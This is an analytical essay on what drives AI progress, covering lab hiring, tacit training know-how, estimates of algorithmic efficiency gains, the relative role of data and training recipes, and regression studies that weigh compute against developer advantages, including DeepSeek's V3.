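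The new people may have made the difference. Meta already had plenty of money and one of the world's largest collections of chips when it made Llama 4, so a shortage of either doesn't explain that model's weakness very well. The people and the organisation changed most afterwards, which suggests that talent mattered. But Meta's capital spending also rose, from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and its researchers could learn from a year of other companies' published work. We can't separate these causes by looking at a single company.

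The comparison with capital spending helps explain the offers. Fifty people at $100 million each would have cost $5 billion, or about 7% of what Meta invested in 2025. The hires could pay for themselves if they made the chips even slightly more useful. Google made a similar bet in 2024, when it paid around $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Shazeer, who had left to found a startup. The deal also included other staff and a licence to the startup's technology. Shazeer left again after less than two years, according to TMTPost's *Two Legends Lost in Three Days* (2026), so the price is better evidence of what Google hoped for than of what it got.

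High pay may change who applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly warned staff that more and more newcomers are there for the money rather than the mission. If such people also leave sooner for a better offer, a lab that raises pay could end up with more talent but less accumulated know-how.

### Knowing more than one can write down

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards the fall, and the curvature needed for a given lean is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

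Polanyi also described a machine for blowing light bulbs that he had seen in Hungary. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one ran for a year without producing a single flawless bulb.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge spreads. In the early 1970s several British laboratories were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Journals had described the design, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already made one work. Advice from a go-between who had never built one wasn't enough, and even good contacts didn't guarantee success.

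Even the successful builders didn't know everything that made their lasers work, so they could leave out something important without meaning to hide it. The wires between certain parts of the laser had to be short, which meant mounting heavy capacitors in an awkward position. People who copied the layout of a working laser got short wires without realising that the length mattered. Others put the capacitors somewhere more convenient and couldn't understand why their lasers failed.

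### Training recipes and a public logbook

AI researchers often call the set of choices that goes into a training run a *training recipe*. It includes choices such as the mix of data, the order in which the model sees it and how the settings change during the run. Someone can write a recipe down, a company can keep it secret, and an employee who leaves can remember it. The tacit part is knowing why the recipe looks as it does and when to depart from it.

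Failed experiments are a large part of this. Suppose a lab tries 200 changes to its recipe, at $500,000 each, and keeps 20 of them. The finished recipe contains the 20 successes. An employee who remembers the 180 failures could save a new employer up to $90 million in experiments, although nothing in the final model shows that those experiments took place. (Some of the failures might work at a larger scale, so such a memory can also mislead.)

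Meta published an unusually good record of this kind of work in 2022. Susan Zhang and colleagues had trained OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3, on 992 GPUs over roughly two months, and they released the logbook in which the on-duty engineers recorded what went wrong. Although OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in a paper two years earlier, Meta's team still went through a series of unstable attempts, then replaced some of its preferred settings with ones closer to those that other developers had published.

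Hardware failures forced the team to restart the main run by hand at least 35 times. The harder decisions came when the *loss*, the measure of the model's errors, shot up instead of falling. The engineers would go back to a saved copy of the model and lower the *learning rate*, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters. They had to decide how far back to go and how much to lower the rate. A copy saved too close to the spike could run into the same trouble, but going back further than necessary threw away good work. They had planned to reduce the learning rate smoothly, but the rate they actually used went up and down in abrupt steps.

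Over time the engineers learned that the outputs of the model's last layer tended to grow before the loss diverged, while a scaling factor that keeps very small values from disappearing in low-precision arithmetic collapsed towards zero. So they began choosing restart points where that factor was still at least 1. They also tried a simpler training procedure partway through, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

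Much of this began as tacit judgement and became written rules that anyone can read. The logbook, like Reflection's more recent account of its own failures, must have saved other teams some trouble. But its entries are more useful to someone who has already watched a large training run. A beginner can read that the loss "exploded" and that the team lowered the learning rate, and still not know how to tell a harmless bump from the start of a collapse. Later models also fail in new ways, so the rules go out of date.

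### How know-how changes employers

Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, so the quickest way for a lab to get it is to hire someone who has it. Zhidongxi reports in *Google Loses Two More Key Researchers* (2026) that Anthropic recruited Alexander Pritzel in June 2026, after he had spent almost 12 years at Google DeepMind, working mainly on training AI systems. Jonas Adler, who left with him, had worked on three generations of Google's Gemini models. Neither could lawfully take Google's code, but both would probably remember which approaches had wasted time. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

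Researchers who change employers bring only part of what their old team could do. Some know-how is specific to a computing cluster or in-house software that the new employer doesn't have. Some is spread across a group, where one person notices that a training run looks odd and another knows whom to contact. Meta hired groups of researchers in the summer of 2025, including several who had worked together before, and still took until the following spring to release its first Muse Spark model.

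Collins's study of laser builders suggests that the number of people at a lab who have worked closely on a successful large training run is a better proxy for skill than conference papers. Outsiders could make a rough estimate of this number from published contributor lists and career histories, but they would have trouble telling an engineer who rescued the run from a colleague who had no part in the rescue, because both would be listed.

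## How much does research insight stretch a given amount of compute?

Researchers usually measure insight by its effect, which is how much less compute a developer needs each year to build a model of a given capability. They use this indirect measure because a list of a model's contributors can't show how good their ideas were, and counting papers or patents doesn't help much either. Labs keep some of their best methods secret, and a small tweak counts as much as the Transformer.

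### Reading the gain off a graph

A graph can show how capability rises with training compute, with compute along the bottom in powers of ten and capability up the side. Training larger and larger models with one method produces a line that rises to the right. A better method produces a line further to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines shows the *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2 × 10²², the gain is 5, and the new method has an efficiency (A) of 5 relative to the old one.

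One could also measure the vertical distance, the extra capability from the same compute, but capability has no natural unit. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising a program's accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five percentage points. Halving the FLOP needed for a fixed result, by contrast, is the same proportional saving at any level of capability.

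If the two lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale, so a single number can describe it. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, a possibility that most published estimates leave out.

### What the residual contains

This gain is the residual usually called "algorithmic progress", so it includes better data as well as better algorithms. It also includes better engineering if the analyst estimates compute from the hardware and assumes that chips always run at 40% of their peak speed. If a team raises its actual share from 30% to 45%, its runs use 50% more compute, but the analyst's estimate doesn't change, so the analyst attributes the better results to insight.

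An analyst who overestimates an old model's compute by a factor of two will double the measured gain. The usual way of counting also leaves out some compute. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capability with about 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold excludes the compute used to train BERT.

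*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to break one of these gains into its causes. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. As a rough guess, the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data, which multiply to 600. On these figures, someone who adjusted only for hardware prices would credit "algorithms" with a hundredfold gain instead of a fivefold one.

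People inside the labs may count engineering twice. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and the essay suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the larger network cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company calls the repair a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and then multiplies it by the growth in chips, it has counted the same improvement twice. (The essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models, which Amodei certainly has.)

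### From ImageNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, made an influential early estimate. They trained later designs until they matched the accuracy AlexNet had achieved on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute to do this than AlexNet had needed in 2012, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and did about half as much arithmetic on each pass. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

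This was a very clean comparison, because every design learned from the same images and the researchers could count the operations directly. Even so, the result depended on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate fall more smoothly in the newer designs, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

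Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, or about 3.9 times less per year. A rerun of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace efficiency would improve 625-fold in a year, but an annual rate means little when it comes from one short interval.

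Retraining every important language model would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to an equation of this form:

L = a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the model's loss on a standard set of texts, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The constants a, b, p and q are fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real numbers stay the same. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the growth that best fits the results.

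Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so their growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. This is close to the actual result: the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

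### Why the published rates differ so much

Anson Ho, who led that study, reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in 2026. The published estimates, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review also covers a later study by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
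| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |

(The range for the 2024 study is wider than in the original paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data.)

Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho adds that this answer might change from day to day. Unlike the 2024 figure, the guess includes post-training.

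The spread comes mainly from a shortage of data. Data is scarce partly because of the secrecy about compute, and partly because models soon get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, so few scores are comparable over many years. With so few data points, one unusual pair of models can dominate the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year.

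Analysts who avoid this problem by using a statistical model have to make assumptions instead. The 2024 study assumed that progress depended only on the date, so that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Any bias in the 2024 rate would carry over into calculations that use it in the law of idea production.

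The answer can also change with the measure of capability. Developers may train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, so gains on those benchmarks can overstate gains in ordinary use. Ho lowers the estimate only slightly for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, since quite different methods give similar results. A direct comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 supports this. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

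Even so, it's hard to see where gains this large could come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts and several other refinements, but both models are recognisably Transformers. Refinements like these would have to be extraordinarily valuable for their combined gain to reach a millionfold.

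### Testing the inventions one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested some of the refinements directly. They trained a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, then removed one newer feature at a time. The model needed 1.44 times as much compute without a newer way of representing each word's position in the text. It needed 1.87 times as much when they moved the step that keeps its internal numbers in a sensible range back to its older position. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

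Combining the gains from separate inventions in this way overstates the total. Multiplying the individual gains from four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55x, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. Each part had been adapted to the others, so removing any one of them lost more than researchers had gained by first adding it.

Gundlach and colleagues found the larger effect when they compared the Transformer with the *LSTM*, the leading design for language before 2017, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both on the same collection of web text at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the loss that the Transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match the lower loss that the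 Transformer reached with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The Transformer's line is steeper, so its advantage over the LSTM should grow with compute. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In the fitted curves, the rest falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in C. Starting from a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, eight tenfold increases would bring it to about 8,000 at 10²³ FLOP.

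Including the other changes they considered, such as a mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM by 2025, when their trend for notable models reached about 10²³ FLOP. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributed a factor of 846, and correcting how developers divide compute between a model's size and its data contributed a factor of nearly 10. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total.

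In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for using a growing compute budget. With 100 times the compute, their rule made the model about 29 times larger and gave it only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that size and data should grow about equally, so each should increase tenfold. Developers call this *Chinchilla scaling*, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the new rule saves. The Saving is a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 7 at 10²³, so the old rule wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

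### Stretching a small experiment a long way

The experiments took three days on eight GPUs and stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Applying the results at 10²³ FLOP requires extending the lines at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that the slopes of the lines might change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain up to 2023 depends on the slopes by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the formula's other constants fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so that finding is much more robust than the total.

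The paper's first version put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. A November 2026 revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold but slightly raised the gain at the smallest scale, from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold.

The LSTM may also be poorly tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Switching off one technique that older LSTMs relied on lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so further tuning might narrow the gap with the Transformer. But the Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps the chips busier than an LSTM does by reading them in order, and counting FLOP leaves out this advantage.

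### Insights that pay only at scale

If the gain from an insight depends on compute, the formula A × C no longer separates the idea's contribution from the chips' contribution. Doubling a Transformer's compute raises its effective compute 2.6-fold (2^1.39) if the baseline is an LSTM, but only 2-fold if the baseline is another Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading this can be over time. They imagine a developer who has no new ideas and trains the same kind of Transformer with a mixture of experts every year, using more compute each time. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but show a constant twofold gain, and so no improvement over time, when compared with a Transformer without the mixture of experts.

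Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) examines how much the same inventions would have helped if nobody had used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the first version's figures, the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 140 came from the ideas and the compute jointly, since the extra chips would have achieved much less without the Transformer, which would itself have been a more modest success without them.

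An insight can also wait years for the compute that makes it valuable. *Multi-query attention*, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, dates from 2019. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. Josephson's team measured a combined gain of about 3.5 from three changes that help at any size, compared with published gains of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. (One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so by the narrower definition it raises utilisation rather than method efficiency.)

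Measured progress in a given year may therefore come more from that year's spending than from its research. If budgets stopped growing, the measured rate of progress could fall even if researchers' ideas were as good as before.

Gundlach and colleagues may understate this effect. They treat mixture of experts as a fixed gain of at most twofold, but Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

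### Is most of it better data?

Beren Millidge (2025) offers a different explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which Millidge likens to preparing a child for an exam from birth.

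Spending on data is consistent with this. Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. But Qwen3's dataset was also bigger than Llama 2's, so quality doesn't explain all of the difference. Millidge also admits that the case rests more on experience than on detailed evidence. Ho finds the data explanation plausible but isn't sure it fits the estimates, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

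The two explanations partly concern different measurements. Gundlach et al. and Ho et al. (2024) both measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Training on mathematics problems does little to help a model predict Wikipedia articles, so better data of this kind would hardly affect their results. Millidge is discussing benchmarks, where such data matters a great deal. The Transformer could therefore account for most of the improvement in loss since 2012, while better data accounts for most of the recent improvement on benchmarks.

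Millidge proposed finding out by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, combined them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the whole period, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

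Those factors would multiply to a 44-fold gain. But when the experimenters compared the oldest combination directly with the newest, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The benefits of data and recipes therefore seem to overlap when measured in compute, although the experimenters found that the effects on benchmark scores were mostly additive.

The result supports Millidge for small models since 2019, but it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. All seven recipes were Transformers, so the experiment didn't measure the largest algorithmic change, which was the switch to Transformers. It also stopped at a scale where Chinchilla scaling makes almost no difference. Both teams found that, at small scales, later improvements to the Transformer helped only as much as a few times more compute would.

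Choosing data carefully may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb more of it and may run short of good text. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. How much a dataset appears to help also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText in the crossed experiment, probably because the tests were in ordinary English, and a programming test might have reversed the result.

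Repeating the experiment at larger scales would do most to settle the question. If the gain from data stayed near 12 while the gain from recipes remained small, Millidge would be right about the models that matter most. If the data gain shrank and the recipe gain grew, the dependence on scale would be the better explanation. The tests would have to cover skills that nobody had in mind when choosing the data, or the newer datasets would have an unfair advantage. At the chip price used earlier and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $125,000, so the four runs needed to test two recipes on two datasets would cost about $500,000, plus tuning. A frontier lab could easily afford that and may already know the answer.

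Even that experiment would cover only the first stage of training. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. This method needs suitable problems, which were much less useful before the method worked. It also needs a model that already solves some of them, since otherwise there is no success to reward, and training a model to that point took compute.

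## How much credit do money, talent and insight deserve relative to compute?

Researchers can retrain a small model with old data and a new recipe, but they can't rerun the history of OpenAI with half the money or a different staff. To weigh compute against the inputs behind it, they have to work from records of what happened. A comparison of models from many developers found that compute matters far more than the other inputs at the frontier. In an equation fitted to decades of economic statistics, a given percentage increase in researchers matters four times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. Surveys of people in the field gave mixed answers.

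### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, set out to learn whether leading developers have methods their rivals lack or have simply used more compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They calculated training compute with the usual formula, C = 6ND, and fitted this equation:

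ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the *log-odds* of a right answer, a scale on which going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and β is the rise in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute. All models from the same period have the same δ, which reflects methods that everyone adopted. All models from the same developer have the same ν, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

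The estimate of β is 0.79. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The other terms can be converted into compute as well:

compute factor = 10^(term / β)

For shared progress, δ is 0.69 in the last of the three periods, so the factor is 7.5. A model from the first period, which ended in September 2023, needed 7.5 times as much compute as a model released between July 2024 and March 2025 to get the same score.

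At the frontier, though, compute grew far more than that. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 84.6% and used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise this as 80 to 90%.

The difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from the first to the second. Compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI by 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse.

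Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14%, and 47% is specific to the model. These figures describe how models differ from one another, while the 80 to 90% describes how the best ones got so good, so both can be true. The data also include hundreds of fine-tuned variants (models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose). Variants of the same original model can score very differently, even though the study assigns them the same compute figure.

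The estimates change a good deal depending on which models are included. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the factor for shared progress falls from 7.5 to about 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. For the half of those models that used the most compute, the factor rises to about 51, while β falls to 0.47. With that β, 5,000 times as much compute would have raised the log-odds by only 1.7. That is still most of the improvement at the frontier, but better methods could account for a larger share of it.

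Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute this takes. With the ten excluded models added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Because developers have since relied heavily on reasoning models, the study describes the years up to early 2025 better than the present.

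### Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage

The table converts each developer's ν into a compute factor relative to small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors with β held at 0.79.

| Developer | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 0.2 to 550 |
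| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges alone rule out using these numbers to rank researchers by talent. Such a ranking would make Microsoft's researchers 26 times as good at using compute as DeepSeek's and almost six times as good as OpenAI's. The sample has too few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to show even that they used compute better than small developers did.

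Microsoft's range is much narrower, so its advantage is unlikely to be chance. But most of it probably comes from the kind of model Microsoft was making. Its Phi models are small, and Microsoft trained them largely on carefully chosen web pages and textbook-style material that larger models had written. Microsoft acknowledges in its Phi-4 report that the earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4. As with DistilBERT, the total leaves out the larger model's compute, so Phi looks extraordinarily efficient. Textbook-style material also prepares a model well for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. The Phi models have been noticeably weaker at recalling miscellaneous facts, which MMLU-Pro tests less.

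Nvidia's case is even clearer. Its Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% in the study, with about 10^21.4 FLOP. Google's Flan-UL2 had needed 50 times as much to reach that level in early 2023. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The larger model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If that compute counted too, Minitron would have needed several times more than Flan-UL2, not 50 times less. (Nvidia can reuse the larger model many times, so charging all of it to Minitron would be unfair in the other direction.)

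Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning strategies and engineering excellence as possible ingredients of ν, and don't claim that it measures talent. Their results also show that we can infer little about a particular model from the company that made it. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of ε use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th percentile, after allowing for the developer and the period. The skill of a company's staff can't have changed that much from one model to the next. On a test of difficult mathematics the gap is 186-fold, presumably because some developers trained certain models specifically for mathematics.

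### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is surprising, because people usually cite DeepSeek as proof that good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. The fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that did about as well on many tests as the best American models that didn't reason at length. R1, a reasoning model based on V3, followed in January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

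According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The report excludes earlier research and experiments from that figure, a qualification that many news stories dropped. V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

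Mertens and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the formula gives if we count all 671 billion parameters. The chips can't have done that much arithmetic in the time reported, because even running nonstop at peak speed in the fastest number format, they would have managed only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If we count only the active parameters, V3 is about 18 times as efficient as it appears in the study. DeepSeek's other models would change by different amounts, so we can't simply multiply the published factor of 2.3 by 18, but that factor is almost certainly too low.

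The correction also weakens the finding about the frontier. To check their results, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the large proprietary models whose size they had taken from outside estimates. V3 then became the best model in the data, with 73.2%. Between Llama 2 70B and V3 the log-odds rose by about 1.8, and by the study's count, greater compute accounts for 1.5 of that, or about four fifths. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it would account for less than 0.5, or about a quarter. (This keeps β at 0.79. Correcting every mixture of experts in the data would change β as well.)

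The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is one of those outside estimates, from the website LifeArchitect.AI. OpenAI hasn't published the model's design. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts and the estimate counts all its parameters, the 5,000-fold increase in compute is also too high, which would help explain why the model scored below the equation's prediction. Compute could still be the largest factor at the frontier, but the 80 to 90% figure needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

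Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times as much as V3, and scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. Much of the gap in compute comes from Meta's choice to use all the model's parameters for every token, which it expected would make training more stable. The alternative, a mixture of experts, was already public, and Meta could have used it.

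Getting the design to work well on the available chips took skill. The H800, a version Nvidia made for China, had slower connections between chips, which especially hamper a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication routines and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. They also did most of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit format. The chips ran at about a third of their standard 16-bit peak, counting only the operations the formula includes, which is ordinary for a large run but good for such a design. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

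Some of V3's efficiency may have come from other companies' compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek has since said that its web data contained text written by OpenAI's models but that it hadn't collected it on purpose. Either way, V3 would have benefited from training that isn't counted in its total, as Phi did, though probably to a smaller degree.

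DeepSeek also had a rich owner, capable researchers and enough chips for a great many experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, many times the 2,048 that trained V3. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also said that its researchers were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, not famous names from abroad. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that insight and skill can cut the compute needed for a final training run by a factor of ten, but it doesn't show that a lab can acquire them without much compute.

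### Fifty years of computers and computer scientists

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked at the whole field's progress over about five decades, using a standard production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is the field's output, such as the number of AI papers or patents in a year. K is the stock of computing power, estimated by dividing American investment in computers by the price of a FLOP per second and allowing for old machines going out of use. L is the number of Americans working as computer scientists and systems analysts. A covers everything else that affects productivity, so it is broader than the method efficiency in the formula for effective compute.

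The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.20, raising K by 1% raises output by about 0.2%, while raising L by 1% raises it by about 0.8%. Douglas and Verstyuk took α from the 2017 payroll of the American research and development industry rather than fitting it to the history of AI. Wages made up about 80% of that industry's value added, which is sales minus the cost of goods and services bought from other firms.

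The exponent α can be inferred from payroll data if employers pay workers what they add to output. Under the formula, one more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L. At that wage, L workers earn (1 − α)Y in total, which is a share 1 − α of output. The remaining share, α, goes to capital.

If compute (K) doubles every two years, roughly as Moore's law predicts, and the number of researchers stays the same, K is 32 times as large after ten years. Output doubles over the same period, because 32^0.2 = 2. This matches the record fairly well, since AI papers and patents each doubled about every ten years.

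Compute still comes out as the main driver of progress because it grew so much faster than the workforce, even though each percentage point of workforce growth adds more to output than a percentage point of compute growth. To double output by hiring alone, the field would have needed 2.4 times as many people (2^(1/0.8) = 2.4).

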